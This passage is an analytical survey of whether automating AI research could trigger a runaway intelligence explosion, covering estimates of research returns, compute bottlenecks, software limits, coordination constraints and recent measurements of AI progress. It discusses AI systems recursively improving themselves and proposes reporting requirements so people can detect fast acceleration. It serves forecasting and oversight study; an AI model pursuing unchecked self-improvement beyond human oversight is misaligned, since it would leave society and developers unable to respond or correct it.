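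The value of k is well documented. Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* and the Nuclear Museum both give about 1.0006, the former specifying that all neutron absorbers were removed. The doubling time of a tenth of a second is less certain, because it implies that a prompt generation lasts less than a tenth of a millisecond. If a generation lasts closer to a millisecond, the level would have doubled in about a second, still roughly a hundred times as fast as it did. Accounts also differ on how long the reaction ran, though this doesn't affect the comparison of speeds. Yudkowsky gives 28 minutes, while Physics Today's *First self-sustaining nuclear reactor* (2015) gives 4.5 minutes at about half a watt.

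AI research also combines fast and slow feedback loops. Yudkowsky calls an AI "prompt critical" if it can reinvest its gains quickly, for example by rewriting its own software, without waiting for new chip factories. If the fast loops cannot sustain acceleration without the slow ones, the slow ones limit how quickly progress accelerates. A small further improvement could then let the fast loops sustain acceleration alone, and progress could speed up sharply even though total returns had barely changed. In Fermi's pile, raising k from 1.0006 to about 1.006 would have let prompt neutrons sustain the chain reaction alone.

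Yudkowsky presents the reactor as an illustration and does not argue that AI must behave like uranium. One difference is that Fermi had calculated in advance that the pile would become self-sustaining between its 56th and 57th layers. His team then withdrew a neutron-absorbing rod in small steps and watched the neutron level rise and level off after each one, until finally it kept rising. Nobody has a comparable theory of how hard it is to improve an AI system, so observers have to rely much more on the curve of past progress.

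### What measurements can still establish

Ord sketches a path on which that curve would be hard to read. Human researchers first produce steady exponential growth. As AI systems take over more of the work, the generation time falls towards machine speed and the growth rate rises. Once the generation time reaches its lower limit, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, until the software level approaches its own limit and flattens. Someone who extrapolated from the rising growth rate would wrongly predict a singularity, while someone who expected the rise to end soon could still underestimate how fast progress would be afterwards. The fast exponential phase depends on Ord's assumption that each cycle of the feedback loop multiplies the software level by the same factor. If the gains shrank because ideas became harder to find, growth would slow earlier.

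Ord concludes that returns measured over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity unless observers assume a particular form of equation, because the outcome also depends on returns at levels that AI has not reached. Suppose a measure of AI capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. The standard equation would suggest that the measure will reach infinity at a finite date, but it never will if the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month. Ord still counts returns above the threshold as evidence for an explosion and returns below it as evidence against one. He also recommends looking at how the returns are changing, and at how far and how quickly the generation time can fall.

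His second conclusion is that measurements of AI capability are too rough and noisy to resolve the small differences that decide the eventual outcome near the threshold. Those differences hardly matter in the first few years, so changes in r or in the generation time are a greater risk to a forecast. As automation spreads, a measurement of either can go out of date within a year or two.

The constant tenfold speed-up that Ord considers dangerous would also widen the capability gaps between successive systems. With six months between new systems, each would contain five years of progress at today's rate. Ord warns that such large jumps would leave society no chance to learn from the problems of intermediate systems, and that a developer a few months ahead of its rivals would have a much larger lead in capability. A warning system that responded only to a rising growth rate would miss this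 danger after the initial rise, so it also has to track the rate itself.

Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training stage and for later training on tasks with checkable answers. Companies could get these figures from their project records, whereas an estimate of r depends on a model of how research works. A falling generation time would show that one of the limits on the loop's speed was weakening, but not which side of the threshold the loop was on.

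## What past research says about the returns to AI research

Nobody can observe r under full automation yet, so researchers estimate it from periods when people did nearly all the work. They compare how fast some kind of software improved with how fast the effort to improve it grew, and assume that automated researchers would face the same returns. Central estimates for software range from about 0.8 to 4, and most published intervals include 1.

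### Two ways to estimate r

The quick method divides one growth rate by another. When research effort grows steadily, the pace of progress settles where the extra effort just makes up for the harder ideas. In the growth equation, λ times the growth rate of effort then equals β times the growth rate of the software level, so

$$r=\frac{\lambda}{\beta}=\frac{g_A}{g_E}$$

where g_A is the growth rate of the software level and g_E that of research effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, recommend this ratio for rough estimates only. In the US economy from 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research inputs by 5.15%, which gives an r of 0.27. The ratio is accurate only if the pace has settled. If effort has recently begun to grow faster, the pace is still catching up, and the ratio is lower than the true r.

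The other method fits the growth equation to a record of progress over time. The equation has three unknowns (λ, β and a constant that sets the scale), so fitting it requires the software level on at least four dates, and more if progress fluctuates at random. Erdil and colleagues look for the values that make the observed path most likely when the record is long, and use Bayesian inference when it is short. Bayesian inference starts from a broad spread of possible values and narrows it using the available data.

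Even a long record may not be enough to estimate λ and β separately. If effort and the software level both grow exponentially, many pairs of exponents with the same ratio fit equally well. The US series for research effort and productivity have a correlation of 0.974, and Erdil and colleagues estimate that this makes 67 annual observations about as informative as three. Their fit gave an r of about 0.25 but left both exponents very uncertain. A standard test could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean research effort had no effect on productivity.

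This matters for warning time because how quickly progress accelerates depends on λ − β. Suppose r is 1.07 and the software level currently doubles every 4.5 months. Under full automation with fixed computing, the pace of progress doubles after about three years if λ is 1.4, but after more than eight years if λ is 0.5.

### Chess, vision and language models

The best data on software come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers estimate how much each change improves its play. More computing time also improves its play, so Erdil and colleagues could convert each gain into an equivalent amount of computing. They measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Epoch AI, where the three worked, considers this weak evidence against self-sustaining acceleration. The effort measure counts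 tests rather than people, so it does not isolate the returns to labour.

Erdil and colleagues had much less data for four other kinds of software. For each, they compared a single figure for the average speed of progress with growth in the number of authors publishing in the field. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) lists the central estimates: 1.1 for linear programming (a method of optimisation), 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve satisfiability problems (a type of logical puzzle). With one data point per field, nobody can check whether the growth equation fits, and the results depend partly on the spread of values assumed at the start.

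These figures also measure different kinds of efficiency. The vision estimate is about the computing needed to train a system, and the reinforcement learning estimate is about how much experience a system needs. But the feedback loop depends on the cost of running a system.

In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill applied the same approach to three fields of AI, including language models, and measured research effort by the number of published papers. According to Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9.

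| Field | Study | Measure of research effort | Central r | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) |
| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | Publishing authors | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 (90%) |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | Published papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 (90%) |
| Reinforcement learning | Ho and Whitfill | Published papers | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 (90%) |
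| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | Published papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) |

Only the interval for language models lies wholly above 1. This is the most relevant field, but its papers are a poor record of the effort behind language models, because many of the field's methods came from elsewhere and companies do not publish much of their work.

Eth and Davidson combined such estimates with their own judgement. They reasoned that the efficiency figures leave out two kinds of progress, each of which could as much as double r, and arrived at a best guess of about 1 to 4. They then lowered it to about 0.5 to 2 if computing power stays fixed, because growth in computing power may have driven some of the past gains. They also expect r to fall as software approaches its physical limits.

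### Separate returns for efficiency and capability

Tadepalli's two returns, of which the lower decides the outcome, are also ratios of growth rates. Efficiency returns compare growth in AI research output per unit of computing with growth in research labour. Capability returns compare growth in research labour with the growth of a ceiling, the most research output possible while some tasks still need humans:

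$$r_E=\frac{g_\nu}{g_R} \qquad r_C=\frac{k\,s\,g_h}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R}$$

The table explains the six inputs. Growth rates are in log points a year, a scale on which 0.69 means doubling every year.

| Input | Meaning | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| g_ν | Growth in efficiency on a fixed set of tasks | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 |
| g_R | Growth in research labour at leading companies | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 |
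| g_h | Growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 |
| s | Share of that growth due to software rather than computing | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 |
| k | How quickly the amount of remaining work falls as tasks get longer | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 |
| σ | How easily output on one task makes up for a shortage on another | 0.61 | 0–0.83 |

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks from which to count the automated ones, so Tadepalli bases the capability inputs on METR's time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes half the time. If we know what share of research work consists of long tasks, we can use the horizon to calculate how much of the work is automated. With k = 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that previously only humans could do.

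At baseline, capability returns are 3.45, compared with 1.07 for efficiency. Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of the six inputs from their ranges. The 95% interval was 0.60 to 8.22 for capability, wider than the 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws, only capability was above 1 in 37%, only efficiency in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. Across all draws, the lower of the two returns had a median of 0.99.

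The capability figure of 3.45 is well above the median across the draws, 2.01, because its baseline values of k and σ both lie towards the high end of their ranges. The estimate of k comes from just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. When Tadepalli included tasks longer than one hour, k fell to 0.52. That change alone lowers capability returns to about 1.4.

Efficiency was still the lower return in 80% of the draws, and it was the largest source of uncertainty. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the variance in whether acceleration sustains itself, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. Both returns were above 1 in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency progress, and in none of the slowest fifth.

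Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The figure is the share of draws from ranges that he chose to cover the published evidence, and the model leaves out the computing power that experiments need. The model also treats better-than-human judgement about which research to pursue only as an efficiency gain on that task, so it excludes an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement.

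### How four efficiency estimates became one

The baseline rate of 0.92 is a weighted average of four very different estimates.

| What the estimate measures | Growth in log points a year | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Computing needed to run open models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, inferred from prices | 1.17 | 1/2 |
| Computing needed to train language models to a fixed performance | 0.99 | 1/6 |
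| Computing needed to train image classifiers to a fixed performance | 0.92 | 1/6 |
| Gains in language models that do not depend on the scale of computing | 0.09 | 1/6 |

The first estimate gets half the weight because it measures the cost of running AI systems, although it covers only a few models over a short period. The last estimate comes from researchers who retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefits depend on the scale of computing contributed a factor of 2,700, so the gain that is independent of scale was only about 2.6-fold.

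The central estimate of efficiency returns can fall above or below the threshold of 1, depending on how the four estimates are combined. The first estimate alone gives 1.36. Leaving out the last and keeping the relative weights of the others gives 1.26. A weighted geometric average of all four, which is more sensitive to very low values, gives 0.83. The published 1.07 is a reasonable compromise, but its closeness to 1 depends on the weights.

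The spread around the average is probably too narrow as well. Tadepalli averaged the uncertainty within each source but added none for the disagreement between sources. The range of 0.42 to 2.02 lies far above the lowest estimate, 0.09, so the simulation assigns almost no probability to a value that was used to set its baseline.

### Which way the estimates err

Estimates of r can differ several-fold depending on whose effort is counted. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, while research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown by about 23% a year. Dividing Tadepalli's efficiency rate by the slower growth would raise efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 4.4. Neither count is right. Leading companies use ideas from universities and competitors, so their staff growth overstates the growth of the effort behind their progress,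 which makes r look too low. A count of the whole sector includes many people whose work never reaches the leading models.

Erdil and colleagues note a related problem in new fields, where a narrow count of researchers starts from a low base and can grow far faster than a broad one. Using headcount also assumes that all researchers are equally productive. If companies hire less productive people as they expand, real effort grows more slowly than headcount and r is higher than estimated. Help from AI systems has the opposite effect, because it adds effort that headcount doesn't include.

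The growth rates used to estimate r often come from different periods. Tadepalli divides efficiency growth, much of it measured over the decade from 2012, by staff growth measured mostly since late 2022. He acknowledges the mismatch. Hiring was unusually fast in the later period, and if efficiency had not yet responded fully to the added staff, the ratio understates r.

Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as fine-tuning, better prompts and software that lets the model use tools. Including them would raise r. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which single such innovations often had the same effect as a fivefold increase in training compute, at least in particular areas. They also raise their estimate to account for new capabilities, a second omission, but this adjustment does not apply to Tadepalli's model, where greater capability cannot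 make up for slow efficiency progress.

Some fits produce a λ above 1, including the best fit for the US economy (1.33) and the average of 1.40 that Chan and colleagues used in their worked example. Tadepalli's model excludes values this high. Since the data determine the ratio of λ to β, r, much better than either exponent, a λ that is too high usually comes with a β that is too high. The estimate of r may then be about right, but the estimated acceleration is too fast.

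### Whether experiments need ever more computing

Growth in computing may be the largest source of error in these estimates. Computing expanded alongside research effort in AI, so counting only people overstates their contribution, because some of the gains came from more or larger experiments. Tadepalli cites a calculation by Ho and Whitfill that includes experimental computing as a research input. If computing makes up two thirds of the cost, total input grows by 1.15 log points a year instead of 0.86, and estimated efficiency returns fall from 1.07 to 0.80.

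If computing stops growing, whether AI research can keep accelerating depends on how well labour can replace computing. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) measures this with the elasticity of substitution, which is how strongly companies shift from one input to the other when relative prices change. Above 1, the two inputs replace each other easily, and the usual threshold of r = 1 applies. At exactly 1, r is multiplied by labour's share of research, so a one-third share would reduce Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63. Below 1, a fixed stock of computing limits research output, and no number of automated researchers can sustain acceleration unless new ideas become easier to find.

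Whitfill and Wu collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and these companies used much more of it per employee. When they treated computing itself as the input, they estimated from this shift that the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour was 2.58, which means labour can easily replace computing.

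In a second version, the input was the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of computing became cheaper. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour cannot replace these experiments at all.

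The two versions therefore point to opposite outcomes, and the data are too weak to show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for each company's research computing, so they used a ratio from OpenAI, which reportedly spent a third as much on research computing as on training computing in 2024. They applied this ratio to every company and year, which makes the number of possible large experiments constant over the whole period. They concede that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

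The standard error of 0.34 also understates the uncertainty in the first estimate, which fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of computing. That is on the other side of the value that separates the two outcomes, although they describe their results as qualitatively similar across such checks.

Better measurements would have to show how far researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing. They also expect automated researchers to design experiments more carefully and stop unpromising ones sooner. But if each past increase in computing opened up a new set of easy discoveries, progress with a fixed amount of computing would get harder faster than past data imply.

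### The chance that the true value is close to 1

Neither of Whitfill and Wu's results implies a value of r near 1. If labour easily replaces computing, the historical estimates still apply, and several of them are well above 1. If large experiments are indispensable, the feedback from extra labour eventually disappears. Averaging these possibilities might still give a value near 1. An estimate centred on 1 can therefore reflect uncertainty about which side of the threshold r is on, rather than evidence that r is close to it.

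An estimate can have a median near the threshold and still put most of its probability elsewhere. Tadepalli's lower estimate of the return has a median of 0.99, almost exactly at the threshold, but its 95% interval runs from 0.44 to 2.21. If the estimate is approximately log-normal, only about 19% of the values fall between 0.9 and 1.1. Forethought's simulations, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, use a range of 0.4 to 3.6. If the values are spread evenly on a log scale across that range, only about 9% fall between 0.9 and 1.1.

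The next table applies the same approach to other estimates. The percentages are approximations calculated from the published intervals, and the Eth and Davidson row assumes the same kind of spread as the Forethought row.

| Estimate | Below 0.9 | Near-critical (0.9–1.1) | Above 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, lower of the two returns | 41% | 19% | 40% |
| Forethought, 0.4 to 3.6 | 37% | 9% | 54% |
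| Eth and Davidson, 0.5 to 2 with fixed computing | 42% | 14% | 43% |
| Erdil and colleagues, chess | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1% | 4% | 95% |

Chess has the highest near-critical share and the best data, but it differs most from modern AI research. The share is lowest for language models, where the measure of effort is weak and the estimate doesn't account for fixed computing. In the broader estimates, the chance of near-critical returns is roughly between one in ten and one in five. Only about half of that chance is for values above 1, where a slow acceleration could sustain itself.

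These percentages depend on how researchers combine their sources. Tadepalli's efficiency returns alone have about an 18% chance of being near-critical. If we instead assume that one of his four efficiency estimates is right, and use his weights as the probabilities, that chance falls to about 13%, while the chance that efficiency returns exceed 1 barely changes. Disagreement between sources makes both a clear fizzle and a fast acceleration more likely, and the cases in between less likely.

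Researchers could still detect a near-critical value with more precise data, but they would need it for more than one input. Even if they knew that efficiency grew by exactly 0.92 log points a year, Tadepalli's range for the growth of research labour would allow efficiency returns between 0.80 and 1.44. That is more than three times as wide as the near-critical range, even before accounting for experimental computing.

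Nothing in the growth equation makes r tend towards 1, since duplicated work and harder ideas have separate causes. Eth and Davidson suggest that people could still keep progress close to a constant pace. Governments and companies might impose limits when AI progress seemed too fast and lift them when it seemed too slow, as many governments did with restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic. The pace would then be better evidence of those decisions than of the returns to research.

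## How falling returns near the limits of software change the acceleration

Software cannot improve forever on fixed hardware, so a loop that starts well above the threshold must eventually fall to it. Forethought notes that nobody will ever get the performance of a top human expert out of a basic calculator. The effective limit of software is the highest software level that research can reach on given hardware. Close to that limit, even an enormous research effort achieves little, so r must drop below 1 before software gets there. If computing power is fixed, progress is fastest when r passes through 1.

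Ideas can get harder to find even if software has no such limit. With a constant β, each doubling of the software level is harder than the last by the same factor, and the doublings never run out. Tadepalli mentions two easy gains that AI research has already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. If the supply of such ideas is finite, that factor must grow. Tadepalli's model has no such ceiling, so acceleration never ends in the 49% of draws where it sustains itself.

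A limit may stay invisible for a long time. Ord points out that exponential growth often turns out to be the start of an S-shaped curve, and gives the standard equation for one:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=kA\left(1-\frac{A}{K}\right)$$

Here K is the ceiling and k is the initial pace. When A reaches 1% of the ceiling, the pace is only 1% below its initial value. Ord expects accelerating growth could fit the data just as well until A nears an upper limit. Returns could also start to fall much earlier, and the most detailed simulation of the loop assumes they do.

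### How much room software has left

For Forethought's simulation, Davidson and Houlden estimate that software will be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) below its effective limits when AI systems take over all AI research. They measure this distance by training efficiency, or how little computing it takes to train a system to a given ability.

One estimate starts with the human brain, which learns over a lifetime using roughly 10²⁴ basic arithmetic operations. If the first AI system able to automate AI research needs 10²⁸ operations of training, it learns four orders of magnitude less efficiently than a person. Because both numbers are uncertain, the estimate widens this gap to between two and six orders of magnitude.

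The remaining gains would come from learning more efficiently than humans do. For language models, a common rule is to train on about 20 pieces of text for each adjustable parameter. The brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ connections but, at one data point a second, takes in only about 10⁹ in 30 years. By the language-model rule it is badly undertrained, and a system with the same performance could learn with four to five orders of magnitude less computing. Davidson and Houlden concede that the brain may follow a different rule, and allow a gain of anywhere from 10-fold to 100,000-fold. They add a further gain of at least 3- to 10-fold because human experts spend little of their lives learning things relevant to AI research, and more for better teaching material and learning algorithms. The total gain over human learning is between 4 and 10 orders of magnitude.

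### The simulation and what drives its results

Let D be the number of software doublings between full automation and the limits, and r₀ the returns at the start. Each doubling lowers r by the same amount, so that r reaches zero at the limits. If Tᵢ is the time the i-th doubling takes, the rule is

$$r_{i+1}=r_i-\frac{r_0}{D}, \qquad T_{i+1}=T_i\times 2^{\lambda\left(\frac{1}{r_i}-1\right)}$$

The exponent λ stays fixed, with a median of 0.3, so β rises as r falls. β reaches 0.3 at the threshold and grows without bound near the limits of software, where progress stops.

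Davidson and Houlden ran a Monte Carlo simulation, applying this rule many times with randomly drawn values for the initial speed-up, r and the distance to the limits. They drew each value from its estimated range, with the draws spread evenly on a log scale. For each run, they counted how many years of AI progress, at recent rates, happened in a single year. Since they credit software with half of recent progress, three years of overall progress means six years of software progress. For comparison, three years separated the language model GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT.

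They report about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. The table compares their unrounded results with a simple calculation that keeps only the initial speed-up and then holds the pace constant, as if r were exactly 1 and software had no limits.

| Progress achieved | Within one year, simulation | Within one year, speed-up only | Within four months, simulation | Within four months, speed-up only |
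|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 56% | 60% | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years | 17% | 17% | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, the feedback loop hardly changes the odds, because runs in which progress fades offset runs in which it accelerates. The headline figures therefore depend mostly on expert guesses about the initial speed-up. The loop matters more for short bursts. It doubles the chance of three years of progress in four months and accounts for the entire chance of ten years of progress in that time.

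The assumption about limits also affects the starting value of r. Davidson and Houlden first estimated a median of 1.7 from past research. They then subtracted 0.5, because they expected enough software progress by 2030 to lower r by about that much, at a rate of 0.17 per order of magnitude. In a variant that starts before AI systems have automated all the research, they started r at 1.7 and put the limits 9 to 19 orders of magnitude away. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%, while the chance of three years of progress in one year rose only to 59%.

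In an online discussion of the forecast, one reader objected that the model was far more detailed than anyone's knowledge of its inputs, and that people might mistake its formal presentation for evidence. The reader asked why better data should improve learning by at most 300-fold, or a better algorithm by at most 30-fold, when known physical limits would allow factors of thousands or millions.

Davidson agreed that the estimate of the limits was especially speculative and that a much wider range would be fair, which would make very dramatic outcomes more likely. He disagreed that the model was too complex, because it is four lines of code and critics can enter their own numbers. He also argued that the estimate had some evidence behind it, since ten orders of magnitude is a large gain by the standards of past technologies and returns may already be below 1 when full automation arrives.

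Another reader found that the gains beyond human learning added up to 14 orders of magnitude at the top of their ranges, whereas the paper had 12 and rounded down to 10. Davidson accepted the correction and reran the model with 16. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose from about 15% to about 25%. The objection is therefore much stronger against the forecast of extreme outcomes than against the forecast of moderate ones.

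### Acceleration that starts just above the threshold

Near the threshold the exact distance to the limits matters even less, as a simple example shows. Let β = 1, and let r fall in a straight line to zero over H orders of magnitude of software progress. The software level doubles every 4.5 months at first, and there is no initial speed-up. Each doubling multiplies the pace by 2 to the power r − 1, so the total gain depends on the sum of r − 1 over all the doublings before r reaches 1. On a graph this sum is the area of a triangle, and the peak pace is

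$$g_{\text{peak}}=g_0\times 10^{\,H(r_0-1)^2/(2r_0)}$$

The next table uses H = 10. The last column applies the published rule instead, with λ held at 0.3. All the figures are illustrative calculations from the two rules, not published forecasts.

| Starting r | Software progress before r reaches 1 | Time to the peak, β = 1 | Peak pace, β = 1 | Peak pace, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.9 orders of magnitude | 13 months | 1.11 times the start | 1.03 times |
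| 1.2 | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 19 months | 1.47 times | 1.11 times |
| 1.5 | 3.3 orders of magnitude | 17 months | 6.8 times | 1.5 times |
| 2 | 5 orders of magnitude | 7 months | about 300 times | 2.9 times |

The column for β = 1 overstates the acceleration in the bottom rows, because it requires λ to start at 1.5 or 2, well above the usual maximum of 1. In the top rows, the pace hardly rises under either rule.

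If r stayed at 1.1, the pace would double after 2.7 years. With falling returns, it peaks at 11% above its starting value after about a year, returns to that value after about two years, and falls to half of it after nearly five. The software level still rises about 2,600-fold over those five years. Under the published rule, the pace would take almost seven years to halve.

More room for improvement adds little acceleration when r starts close to the threshold, because the exponent in the formula contains the square of r₀ − 1, which is then close to zero. Starting from r = 1.1, the pace peaks at 7% above its initial level with 6 orders of magnitude of room and at 18% above it with 16. For the pace to double, the limits would have to be 66 orders of magnitude away.

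The way returns fall matters far more. Davidson and Houlden write that their straight-line assumption could "easily be very wrong in either direction". Returns might fall early because further gains require massive experiments, or they might stay close to their initial value until software is within a factor of ten of its limits. In the second case, a loop starting at r = 1.1 would have nine orders of magnitude of steady acceleration, and after 4.7 years its pace would be almost eight times the initial pace. Nobody could tell these cases apart from measurements taken at the start, because both begin with the same r and pace.

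If the computing power available to automated researchers rose 2.5-fold a year, the loop whose returns start at 1.1 and fall steadily would roughly triple its pace within about 16 months. The pace would then decline, even though computing power continued to grow.

### A later runaway or a false alarm

Limits on software could delay a runaway or prevent it, but delay is less common than people hoping for more warning might expect. With r = 1.5 and β = 1, as before, progress would be ten times as fast after just under 12 months if returns never fell. It takes 14 months if returns fall over 16 orders of magnitude, and nearly 17 if they fall over 12. If they fall over fewer than 12, progress never becomes that fast, so the longest delay in this example is about five months.

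When r is high and the limits of software are distant, falling returns make little difference to the people who have to respond. If r starts at 2 with ten orders of magnitude of room, they delay the tenfold point by about two weeks. They still determine how far progress eventually goes, but by then the time to prepare has passed. The slowdown also comes with little warning. If r starts at 1.5 with the same amount of room, the loop crosses the near-critical range in about three months as returns fall.

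Lower starting values of r produce the false alarm. If r starts at 1.2, the pace after six months is up by 19% with falling returns and 23% with fixed returns, a difference few measurements could detect. An observer who assumed fixed returns at that point would be right that progress was speeding itself up, but wrong to expect the equation to break down a little over two years later. After a year the gap is wider, at 37% against 59%. With falling returns, the pace peaks seven months after that, at 47% above its starting level.

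Such an alarm may still justify a response, because progress can remain very fast after an acceleration ends. With an eightfold initial speed-up, the same loop would peak after less than three months at nearly twelve times today's pace. Another acceleration could also follow the peak if superhuman AI systems found a radically new approach that opened up more room for improvement. Forethought's simulation leaves out this possibility.

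### Losses from adding more researchers

Returns could also fall long before software nears its limits. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom Davidson and Houlden cite, doubt that an intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. Nathan Lambert argues in *Lossy self-improvement*, published on Interconnects, that AI systems will become central to building their successors but that friction will prevent runaway self-improvement.

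Lambert thinks the biggest problem is coordinating large numbers of AI agents. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents working on different parts of a problem, but few people could come up with 300 or 400 useful tasks for agents every day. He expects AI systems to have the same difficulty when they take over the planning, partly because similar models tend to propose similar solutions. He compares this to Amdahl's law, which limits how much parallel computing can speed up a job. If a tenth of the job has to be done in sequence, adding workers can't make the whole job more than ten times as fast.

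Lambert also thinks the research that AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single score, but a leading model has to do well on many things at once. He estimates that over 90% of the challenge of a model's later training is in the last 1% to 3% of performance. People will also keep deciding which projects get expensive computing, which is a smaller source of friction.

Chan and colleagues think that fast enough automation could overcome the tasks that are hard to automate. They also think diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion, but they warn that this second conclusion rests on limited data and simplified models.

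In the growth equation, if AI agents waste half their work at every software level, the loop runs more slowly but r stays the same. A λ below 1 already accounts for waste that grows with the number of researchers. Lambert's argument therefore implies a lower r only if duplication gets worse faster than a constant λ implies. He gives good reasons to expect this, but no measurements.

His prediction that progress will look "more linear than exponential" also depends on what is measured. If the software level grew linearly, each doubling would take twice as long as the last. In the example with β = 1, that would mean extra research labour achieves nothing. But a test score that rises by a fixed amount with each doubling of the software level would also grow linearly if r were exactly 1.

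### A limit on how many researchers can work at once

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, describes a problem with the standard model, which implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. In Trammell's example, no number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a factory that makes robots in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds. At any given time, the available tools for dividing and combining work limit how much research effort is useful, and effort above that limit adds nothing.

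The outcome depends on how quickly those tools improve. If they keep up with the growing supply of automated researchers, the acceleration doesn't change. If they improve more slowly, but fast enough to more than offset the rising difficulty of research, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

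The growth equation can represent these cases if we assume that the maximum useful number of researchers rises as the software level to some power θ (theta). Once this maximum is the bottleneck, r is multiplied by θ. At r = 2, acceleration continues as long as each doubling of the software level lets at least 41% more researchers work together usefully. At r = 1.1, the required increase is 88%. A small shortfall in coordination can therefore stall a loop near the threshold when it would not stall a stronger one.

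This makes past returns a weaker basis for conclusions. In Trammell's model, an r below 1 still counts against an explosion, but an r above 1 no longer establishes one. Trammell thinks coordination has usually kept up with the number of human researchers, which would explain why the coordination limit doesn't show in the historical data. But the number of automated researchers could grow much faster.

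Trammell names two obstacles in AI research. First, experiments contain long chains of computation in which each step has to wait for the one before, so more chips allow more experiments side by side but do not shorten any of them. Second, a million AI researchers are useful only if they can make plans that don't overlap, learn from one another's results and combine their work.

The best reply to the first point is that better software can shorten training, because, as Chan and colleagues note, a system can reach a given ability with less training when the training is more efficient. Davidson and Houlden tested a variant of their simulation in which training time must halve whenever the pace of progress doubles, and each halving uses up one extra software doubling. This slowed the acceleration, but it also slowed the later decline, because developers could let training take longer again.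 The chance of three years of progress in one year rose from 56% to 57%. The result assumes that software gains can always shorten training, however short it already is.

Trammell himself answers much of the second point. Copies of an AI system can all start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and can share code and results. Their thinking is currently much less varied than that of a human team of the same size, but developers could eventually make it more varied. Individual systems may also become better at judging which research to pursue, which would speed up progress without adding more systems.

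He expects easier coordination to bring a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together, but not to remove the limit on that number. The increase could cause a false alarm, because progress would accelerate while the new researchers were put to work, then slow once there were more of them than the tools could handle.

Trammell proposes an experiment to find out where that happens. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined task, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and measure how far each group gets in a fixed time. Keeping the time fixed helps distinguish losses caused by parallel work from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Repeating the experiment with better coordination tools would show how quickly the useful group size rises, which he says researchers have barely studied.

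## What current measurements of AI progress show

The strongest current evidence of acceleration comes from one company, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI had caused most of the speedup. The main public index for the whole industry began rising faster in 2024 but has shown no clear acceleration since.

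### Two public measures of progress

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index jointly estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty (a benchmark is a standard set of test problems), which puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. The pace of progress is the number of points gained per year. A chart of scores over time is a straight line if the pace is constant and keeps getting steeper if the pace is rising.

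In data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. In data up to September 2026, the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The pace therefore rose once and then stayed roughly constant. If feedback from AI research had been speeding up progress in public models throughout 2026, the pace should have risen again.

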